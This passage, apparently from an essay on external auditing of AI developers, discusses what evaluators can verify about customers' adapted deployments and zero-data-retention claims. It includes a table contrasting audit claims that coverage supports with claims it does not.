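Embedded evaluators could still answer some of the questions in the inventory without reading customer data. With the developer's permission, they could count deployments by retention setting or get the list of staff who can open flagged conversations. If the developer claims that its risk team can't open a ZDR customer's uploaded files, an evaluator with the same permissions could also try to open a file in a ZDR test account. If the attempt failed, that would be better evidence than a written policy, although it would apply only to that team's permissions.

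At OpenAI, the evaluators would have to arrange this in advance. They may need to speak to the engineers who manage retention, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details, so there is still time to ask that it include customers' adaptations.

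### Sentences an auditor can and cannot support

These examples use the invented developer with 10,000 deployments and the first calculation, with 300 tests.

| Unsupported | Why | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| "No incidents were found in customers' deployments." | The auditor read no conversations, and the developer gets no alerts from 2,000 deployments. | "The developer told us it received no alerts last month from the 8,000 deployments that can send them. We did not read any conversations." |
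| "Fewer than 1% of adapted deployments are unsafe." | The sample came from only 6,000 of them, and passing one test doesn't make a deployment safe. | "With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of the 6,000 deployments we could sample would fail this test. We have no test results for the other 4,000." |
| "The developer cannot see ZDR customers' data." | It processes their prompts and may store files and flagged content. | "As of 25 November, the developer's terms say it does not store these customers' prompts after answering, with the exceptions listed below." |
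| "The insurer's assistant passed a safety evaluation." | The host tested the tuned model before the insurer connected its payments system. | "The tuned model passed the host's test in May. Nobody has shown us a test of the assistant with its current tools." |
| "Customers refused to take part." | The developer never asked some of them. | "The developer forwarded our request to 700 of the 1,200 customers. 450 refused and 250 did not reply." |
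| "We had employee-like access." | The phrase doesn't say whether the access included customer data. | "We had the same access as the developer's risk team, except to customer data." |

The unsupported sentence about incidents is the most dangerous, because it may be literally true. An auditor who can't read any conversations will never find an incident in one. Before writing that it found no problem, the auditor should ask whether it could have seen one. If not, the report should say the auditor could not check.

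Brundage and colleagues' first-level example conclusion is a good model. It begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", so a reader learns the evaluation's length and method of access before its result. For adapted deployments, the same sentence should also state the coverage, because a journalist or buyer may quote only one line.

If the developer insists on removing the coverage figures, the auditor should say so in their place. In the OpenAI pilots, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, and Apollo's reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. An auditor of adapted deployments could ask for the same terms and write: "The developer did not allow us to publish the share of deployments we could test. Readers should not assume that our results apply to most of its customers."
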